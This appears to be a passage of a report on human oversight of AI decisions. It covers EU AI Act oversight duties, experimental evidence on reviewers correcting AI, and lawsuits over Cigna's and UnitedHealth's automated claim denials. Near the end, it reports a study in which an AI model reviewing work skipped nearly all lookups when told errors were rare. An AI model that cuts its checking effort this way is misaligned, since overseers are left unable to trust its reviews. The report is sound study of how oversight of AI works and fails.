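2. **Improving the result of finished human work**, such as polishing the language of a document that somebody has already written.
3. **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them**, such as checking whether a teacher's grades depart from that teacher's usual pattern. The system must not be meant to "replace or influence" the finished human assessment without proper human review.
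4. **Preparing for an assessment**, such as indexing, searching or translating files.

The third condition comes closest to "augment, not replace", but it is stricter because the software may not even influence the person's earlier judgment without proper human review. The article does not define proper review. None of the four conditions covers advice on the decision itself. Most of what companies call augmentation is such advice, so a vendor cannot rely on the claim that its product "only assists" unless the assistance is largely clerical or comes after the person has finished.

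A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone from their personal data, as programs that score loan applicants or résumés do. These programs are therefore high-risk in the EU even if a person studies every file and often overrules the score. California's final rules, by contrast, do not apply to an employer whose reviewer is careful enough.

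The Commission had until February 2, 2026 to publish guidelines on applying the article. It published a draft in May and took comments until June 23 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). Under the draft, as the law firm Freshfields interprets it, human involvement alone cannot keep a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Human involvement may still help a provider argue that its system meets one of the four conditions.

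Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the draft guidelines more narrowly, as saying that adding a person does not help if that person cannot actually overturn the output. A vendor whose customers' staff can do so might claim an exemption on Bauer's reading, but would need a better argument on Freshfields'. The difference does not affect loan or résumé scores, which count as profiling on either reading. The guidelines were still a draft when the law firm Paul Weiss reviewed them in July 2026.

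### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, tell the deployer which measures to take, or do both. How much it must do depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. In the loan example they would work roughly as follows:

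- **Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems.** An officer would need to know, for instance, that the program had seen few self-employed borrowers in training.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The officer should know how easily the score could sway the decision.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** The loan officers in Microsoft's 2018 example would have needed help with this.
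- **Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** The officer can approve an applicant whom the program would refuse.
- **Intervene or stop the system.** A "stop" button or something similar must bring it to a halt in a safe state.

The second item in Article 14 says that people particularly need to be aware of automation bias when a system gives them information or recommendations for their decisions. Vendors, by contrast, usually present this arrangement as the safe one because a person decides.

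A warning about automation bias may not do much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. A provider could display a reminder about automation bias beside every score, but that would not help an officer who has no time to read the files, and the lender, not the provider, sets the workload. The act also requires only that the officer be able to stay aware of the bias, not free of it.

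The Act requires people to confirm each result only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer of such a system may not act on a match until two competent, trained and authorized people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match probably does the most harm in these settings.

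### The deployer's staff

*Article 26* requires the lender, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The lender must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the lender has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

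The article does not mention time or workload, and it leaves the deployer free to organize its own resources. A lender that gave 400 files a day to a well-trained officer with full authority could argue that it had complied. An applicant's lawyer would answer that "necessary support" includes enough time to read each file. The lawyer's reading seems better, since authority is of little use without time to exercise it, but no text cited here states this explicitly.

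Other parts of Article 26 use broader language than California's rules. Deployers of listed high-risk systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. A European lender must give this notice no matter how careful its officers are. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system in the workplace.

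Regulators will find it harder to check whether the overseers can do their job. As Bauer points out, the act asks for a capability, and what an inspector can see is mostly procedure, such as who the overseer is and what training that person received. Bauer also expects the capability to decay fastest where the system works well, because the overseer then has the least practice at correcting it. (Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, which has an interest in the problem being hard.)

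### Approving each decision or watching the system

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which encourages a lender to put an officer in the loop for each decision. Article 14 of the AI Act mostly requires a human on the loop instead. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. The person is in the loop if there would be no decision, and on the loop if the system would decide anyway. Someone who must click "approve" is therefore in the loop, however routine the click has become.

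Baum and Laux argue that oversight under Article 14 is a switch, and that the person must also be prepared for the job and able to step in. They conclude that good monitoring may protect people better than the approval step that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require, since a person can approve decisions without evaluating them.

Suppose the loan program refuses 400 applicants a day, and 20 of the refusals are wrong. One officer must confirm all 400, at 72 seconds each, and could catch all 20 mistakes that day but might catch none. Another officer instead picks 20 refusals at random and spends 24 minutes on each. The second officer will find only one wrong refusal a day on average, but has time to work out what went wrong. If the program misreads the income of self-employed people, for example, the vendor can fix it, which helps later applicants.

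With monitoring, 19 of the 20 wrongly refused applicants in the example stay refused that day unless the officer goes back and looks for similar cases. Baum and Laux recognize that someone who can step in before a result takes effect can change it, whereas someone who reviews the logs afterwards mainly changes how the system behaves in future.

The comparison is also a little unfair to Article 22. Under EU guidance, a lender whose officers approve everything unread has not satisfied that article, even if it escapes detection. Article 22 also lets some applicants ask for a person and contest the result, whereas Article 14 is a design requirement and gives them no such right. The AI Act leaves data protection law in place, so a lender has to comply with both. Monitoring is better at finding faults that affect many people, while an individual right is more useful to someone who has already been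 refused.

A lender may also have the same officer approve loans and watch for when the program goes wrong. Baum and Laux warn that someone who takes part in every decision may lose the distance needed to criticize the system. They suggest that someone outside the daily work should look for patterns across many decisions, or that the software should show officers where their judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

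### What the digital omnibus changed

None of these duties applies yet to hiring or credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a set of amendments meant to simplify the act. The final version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules for listed uses were due to start.

| Subject | Before | After |
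|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From August 2, 2027 | From August 2, 2028 |
| Registering systems exempt under Article 6(3) | Entry includes a summary of the provider's reasons | Entry no longer includes the reasons |
| General staff training on AI | Ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" | Take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level |

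According to the regulation's recitals, the delay was due to the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive. That is a reasonable ground for waiting, but the delay enlarges a gap in the act. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor now has 16 more months to bring a loan program to market, and if the vendor never changes the design much, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to the program. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

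The Commission had wanted to abolish registration for exempt systems. The Parliament and the governments kept it, calling it "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, but reduced the information each entry must contain. The public will be able to see which exemption a vendor claims, such as the one for preparatory tasks, but not why the vendor thinks it applies. The vendor must still document its reasons, and national authorities can ask for them, but journalists and civil-society groups cannot, though they might have spotted a weak justification sooner than an understaffed authority.

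The weaker training duty, which covers staff in general, now states that employers need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Article 26's stricter requirement for overseers has not changed, but it does not apply until December 2027. Until then, the act requires little of a lender regarding how well its loan officers understand the program they use. The recitals justify the change by citing the experience of unnamed "stakeholders" and the burden on smaller companies. This comes close to the fourth degree of evidence for influence, though by business in general rather than any one company.

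According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the European consumer organization BEUC said the political deal of May 2026 weakened key protections, while the trade associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed chance for deeper simplification.

The omnibus also narrowed the rules for AI in products. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as "user assistance", "automation" or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. This exemption treats assistance and automation alike and depends on the consequences of failure, which are probably a better guide to danger than whether a person is nominally in charge.

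Providers still lack detailed instructions on Article 14. The Commission had not yet issued its compliance guidance when it published its draft on classification in May 2026, and in July the omnibus again described the technical standards as delayed. It calls on the Commission to have this support ready in time for the new dates. Bauer argues that, until late 2027, buyers who want to know whether the person overseeing a system could really intervene will have to settle this by contract. That may help a lender choosing loan software, but not the applicant, who has no contract with the vendor.

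## What experiments show about people checking AI decisions

Laws on human oversight are based on the assumption that a competent person with enough time and authority will improve an AI system's decisions. Companies often assume this too when they promise to keep people in the loop, but as Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* points out, people do not always decide better than AI. Green surveyed oversight policies and concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies require.

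Whether human review works depends partly on the standard used to judge it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three, each harder to meet than the last: the person can take over when the system fails, the person can detect its errors, or the two together do better than either alone ("synergy"). A reviewer who detects some errors can still make decisions worse overall by overturning correct answers.

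### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a loan program recommends approving or refusing each of 1,000 applications, and 900 of its recommendations are right. An officer reviews them all and corrects 30% of the errors (30) but wrongly overturns 5% of the correct recommendations (45), so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%.

This officer has some skill, because they are six times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. But right answers are nine times as common, so the officer has nine times as many chances to introduce an error as to correct one. In general, if the program is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and overturns a share *f* of its right ones, accuracy after review is *a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *fa*. Review improves accuracy only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

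The condition gets harder to meet as the program improves. The table shows the same officer reviewing 1,000 recommendations from better and worse programs.

| Program's accuracy | Errors mended | Errors added | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 82% |
| 90% | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
| 96% | 12 | 48 | 92.4% |
| 98% | 6 | 49 | 93.7% |

The officer improves any program that is right less than about 86% of the time and makes any more accurate one worse. In 1,000 cases, the 98% program makes 20 errors. If the officer still caught 30% of them, that would correct 6 cases, so the officer could overturn at most 6 of the program's 980 correct answers without making the results worse.

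An officer who approves everything unread neither fixes nor adds errors, so by this measure a nominal sign-off beats a conscientious but mediocre review. This is awkward for laws that demand real review. However, the calculation counts every mistake equally, and a wrong refusal may hurt an applicant much more than a wrong approval hurts a lender. It also leaves out the value of having a person listen to an objection. And the rates at which the officer overturns right and wrong answers would probably change with the program, since someone who trusts it more will overturn fewer of both.

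Yes-or-no decisions are easier for a reviewer to correct than decisions with many possible answers, because overturning a wrong answer always produces the right one when there are only two options. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis, by contrast, may replace it with another wrong one.

### Results across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

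The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The companies' claim that AI augments people therefore holds up well when the comparison is with unaided people, but it does not follow that adding a person improves the AI.

When people chose from a fixed set of options, the kind of task oversight laws mostly cover, people and AI together scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination scored 0.19 above the better of the two. The gain for creative tasks was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

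It also mattered who was the better judge. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

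Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, so they catch more of its errors and overturn fewer of its correct answers.

In October 2026, the same researchers published an update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents find and read the studies, and audited samples of 30 papers at each stage. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That loss is larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. In both analyses, results varied widely between experiments.

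*AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so most of them probably tested weaker models than those on sale in late 2026. If so, the loss from adding a person to a decision may now be larger. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites a study in which experienced radiologists diagnosed lung cancer from scans with about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for an AI system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that organizations adopt AI systems to make up for human experts' flaws, then ask the same experts to oversee the systems.

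Adding a person may still make a system easier to sell. In an experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), adding a person increased the uptake of automated decisions but made them less accurate.

### Professionals given wrong advice

Many of these experiments recruited members of the public online. Professionals' results are mixed, and too much trust in AI is not always the reason. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly gave some doctors access to GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The 50 doctors each had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained little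 from a tool that was better at the exercise than they were.

Another trial tested what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

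Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. The doctors didn't have to use ChatGPT, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

No group worked without ChatGPT, so part of this gap may come from correct advice helping the second group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a comparison without AI. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no AI advice.

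Professionals may also find some errors harder to reject than others. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's work. The exercise listed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 harsh, and 2 for others, which made the 5 lenient. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the mark came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI system.

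Teachers corrected lenient marks about equally well whether they thought a colleague or an AI had given them. They corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them, ending up an average of 1.6 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.4 when they thought a colleague had. The study's statistical model estimates the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%, which is a modest effect. Even when they thought a colleague had given the mark, teachers left almost half of a three-point error in place. If loan officers behave like these teachers, they will correct the AI least when it is unfairly strict, which is when its errors hurt applicants.

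Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the most likely to accept the AI's harsh marks.

### Oversight and discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

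The researchers first had 528 other people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They used the results to train programs to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" programs used gender and nationality, and they favored men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" programs ignored both. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from a generic program, a fair program or no program, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

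The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory program as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they had favored women and Germans. With the discriminatory program, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair program removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

The professionals often overrode the program. Even when its advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following either program. They overrode the advice partly to suit their own preferences, so the overrides did not remove the discrimination, though a regulator who counted them would have seen what looked like plenty of oversight.

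Choosing strangers in an online game for a few euros differs from hiring a colleague, and the participants themselves questioned some features of the set-up. But those interviewed gave a reason to expect similar problems at work, saying they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's announcement of the study, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), accordingly refers to "going beyond only 'Human' checks".

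### Where reviewers caught the errors

The strongest evidence for human review comes from real decisions by child-protection staff in Allegheny County, whose screening tool scores hotline calls from 1 to 20. After the tool launched in August 2016, a technical fault gave some calls the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculates the correct scores and compares them with the staff's decisions.

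Staff noticed many of the calls the tool had scored too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. These choices seem to have been right, since more than half of the underrated calls they investigated led the agency to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the other calls in that band.

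Staff were less good at correcting for scores that were too high. The tool flagged the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They investigated 57% of the calls that a fault had flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged calls.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer likely reasons for the staff's success. The staff heard the call themselves and could look up the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It may have helped that the tool gave no reasons for its scores, because a neat summary of the wrong data could have discouraged staff from checking the records.

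The study observed decisions after the fact and did not randomize anything. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and a score counted as right if it was what the tool should have displayed, whether or not it was accurate about the child. It is also unclear whether staff who learn the job with the tool will be as good at doubting it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. That was a single before-and-after comparison, but this kind of loss would weaken human oversight over time.

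The Allegheny fault also shows that a system's accuracy can suddenly drop, which the arithmetic of review leaves out. Suppose the loan program is usually right 90% of the time, but only 60% on days when a fault corrupts its data. The officer's review would lead to 15 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 on a normal day and 90 more on a bad one, so it would improve accuracy overall if more than one day in seven were bad. Few lenders would keep such an unreliable program, but the officer might also catch more errors on bad days, when they are more obvious, and review could then help even if bad days were rarer.

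Medicine provides good evidence that AI can help professionals, which is a different question from how well they check its decisions. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez describes, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two readers examined the scans in the standard way. The rate of false alarms was no higher, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Companies can fairly cite this as augmentation, but no group relied on AI alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added to the AI.

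### Attempts to improve review

Several laws, including the US exemption for software that supports doctors, rely on explanations to make review meaningful. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference. In their 2026 update, people using AI improved more over working alone when the AI provided explanations, but this result comes from comparing different experiments and may reflect other differences between them. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people in another experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even when they were given an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

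The results may be mixed because an explanation can persuade people instead of helping them check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A loan officer can check an applicant's income in seconds if the program links to the payslip it used, but a list of the factors behind a score doesn't allow such a quick check. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and still went along with the discrimination.

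**Training and warnings.** The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse without the training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that 93% of people who had been warned noticed some errors, compared with 81.6% of the rest, but the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for much the same general awareness. Rigissa Megalokonomou, who worked on the teacher study, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that it is "not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". Her team is developing training that shows teachers how and when their judgment is likely to fail.

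Warnings about particular cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. Three other language models produced the ratings, so the doctors did better partly because they had help from AI in spotting errors. The ratings would help less with an error that all the models missed.

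Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people like this design less than easier ones. Employers may not like it either, because a loan officer who must decide before seeing the score has to read the whole file, and the program no longer saves much time.

**Effort and incentives.** Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting an AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to correct the figures they flagged as wrong flagged fewer and accepted more errors. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, and skeptics caught more errors. An employer that makes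 officers justify every override but not every approval is therefore probably making review worse.

More time to check may not be enough either. In an experiment described in *Confirmation Bias*, people who researched a question online became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong.

An employer could plant errors in an officer's queue by adding applications with known answers, then count how many mistakes the officer catches. If some of the test cases carried correct recommendations, the employer could also measure how often the officer wrongly rejects them. The tests might also keep officers alert. But *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted errors can overstate how many real ones a reviewer would catch, and cites research showing that people are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. In the two trials with trained doctors, half of the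 recommendations offered to some participants were wrong. Errors are much harder to catch for a loan officer whose program is wrong once in 50 cases.

*Counting the Bandages* also tested what happens when a reviewer expects few errors, though the reviewer was an AI model rather than a person. When the instructions put the error rate at 3% instead of the true 30%, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they gave the true rate, it looked something up every time. But people in experiments may try less hard than they would at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks, so nobody knows exactly how far their results apply to workplaces.

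In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did better, even relative to the stronger partner, when each handled different parts of a task. This result comes from comparing separate experiments, and their 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. But it fits the finding that people add most where they are the better judges. A lender could have the program check an applicant's arithmetic and the loan officer ask about a gap in income. It could also assign whole cases to one or the other, as IBM's banking client planned to do with its fraud alerts. Nobody would then routinely review the program's cases, a situation many oversight rules try to prevent.

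## When human review is only a sign-off

The reviewers in those experiments looked at the cases, but in 2022 doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months without opening the patients' files. Doctors formally made every decision but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in March 2023. Cigna called this description of its process incorrect.

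### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that a nurse would typically screen the claim and pass it to a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer. This process could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so the company often found it cheaper to pay small claims.

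Cigna recruited Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, in 2010 to find savings. His team chose certain tests and treatments and listed the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover each one. If a claim's codes did not match the list, the software marked it for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed such denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about 10 seconds. Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A former official who helped conceive it said the team thought it might fall into a legal gray zone, but the company's lawyers approved it.

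Overwork doesn't explain the speed. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took the doctors about 100 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which is about 40 hours of work at the average speed. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Muney said manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors, which was "not efficient".

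In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test, which costs a few hundred dollars. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the savings depended on nobody reading the file. Cigna added the test despite a warning in its own presentation of "a negative customer experience".

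Two of the doctors said that the claims marked for denial lacked basic information such as the patient's gender. The doctors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled, which measured their speed but not their accuracy.

One of the denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The medical director who signed the letter had denied about 60,000 claims that month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided in his favor, and Cigna paid. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so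 it would rarely learn of such mistakes.

In its published reply, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. According to Cigna, nobody goes without care because the check comes after treatment, doctors in its network should not bill patients for the refused amount, and a doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim. Cigna also says that the software matches codes without any AI or algorithm, that savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the plans, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

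Some of this is persuasive. If the software only applies a published rule, a doctor who checks the same two codes adds nothing, and an insurer might do better to automate openly and offer an easy appeal. But the 94% figure is for claims that the software paid. Cigna also says that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. That is hard to reconcile with a review time of 1.2 seconds, or with Muney's statement to ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

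### The judge and the button

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Its policies said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the software to issue the denials. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the policy's plain language.

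Cigna made a similar argument about a California law that allows only licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd answered that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

Drozd had to assume at that stage that the patients' account was true, so the ruling is not a finding that Cigna did what they allege. Cigna also won several points. It showed that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms entitling them to payment. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, reports that Cigna called the original news story "misleading and inflammatory".

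By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

Drozd's reasoning resembles the EU guidance against fabricating human involvement, though he based it partly on his reading of an insurance policy. The 1.2-second reviews were much easier to judge than the loan officer's 72-second reviews would be.

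### UnitedHealth's prediction tool

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the parent company of another large insurer, concerns a less obvious way for software to take over a decision. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, whose estimates include how long a patient leaving the hospital will need to stay in a nursing facility. Members of the insurer's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that provide Medicare benefits), or their estates, are suing and say the company used the program in place of doctors to cut off payment for care.

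According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. If they are unsure, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who study the patient's records and decide without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the program to plan for a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review each stay. If this is accurate, the program is decision support, and naviHealth's doctors study patients' records before deciding, which Cigna's doctors allegedly did not do.

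The prediction could still affect the outcome before a case reaches the doctor. The health news site STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the program projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a 20-day stay, that is about five hours. A coordinator with such a goal has a reason to refer patients to a doctor as the projected end of the stay approaches. Doctors who judge every case honestly will still deny more stays if they receive more referrals. UnitedHealth says the program is only "a guide".

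A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so nH Predict may not have caused the rise. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). That figure comes from the share of appealed denials that patients won. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the error rate for all denials is probably lower.

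In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because the plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The company then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the named plaintiffs, but the magistrate judge refused.

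The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) went further, requiring UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program's goals, including whether its developers had designed it "to supplant physician decision-making". UnitedHealth also had to produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations, and on the work of its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth could keep the source code and underlying data private.

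These are sensible priorities. The code would show how the program makes a prediction, but personnel records could show what happened to employees who disagreed with it.

On September 1, 2026, the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add a "filed-rate" defense to its answer to the lawsuit, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). This defense prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. The plaintiffs had objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The ruling does not settle whether doctors or the program made the decisions.

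### California's Physicians Make Decisions Act

California's legislature responded to the growing use of such software with the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. The act bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or changing care for reasons of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own medical history and circumstances. The software must also consider the individual patient rather than rely solely on data about groups.

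The act covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so Cigna could not avoid it by arguing that PxDx is only a code-matching program. It also requires that the tools not "supplant" health professionals' decisions, which makes the augmentation claim a legal duty. That requirement probably came from doctors rather than technology companies, since the California Medical Association, which represents the state's doctors, sponsored the bill.

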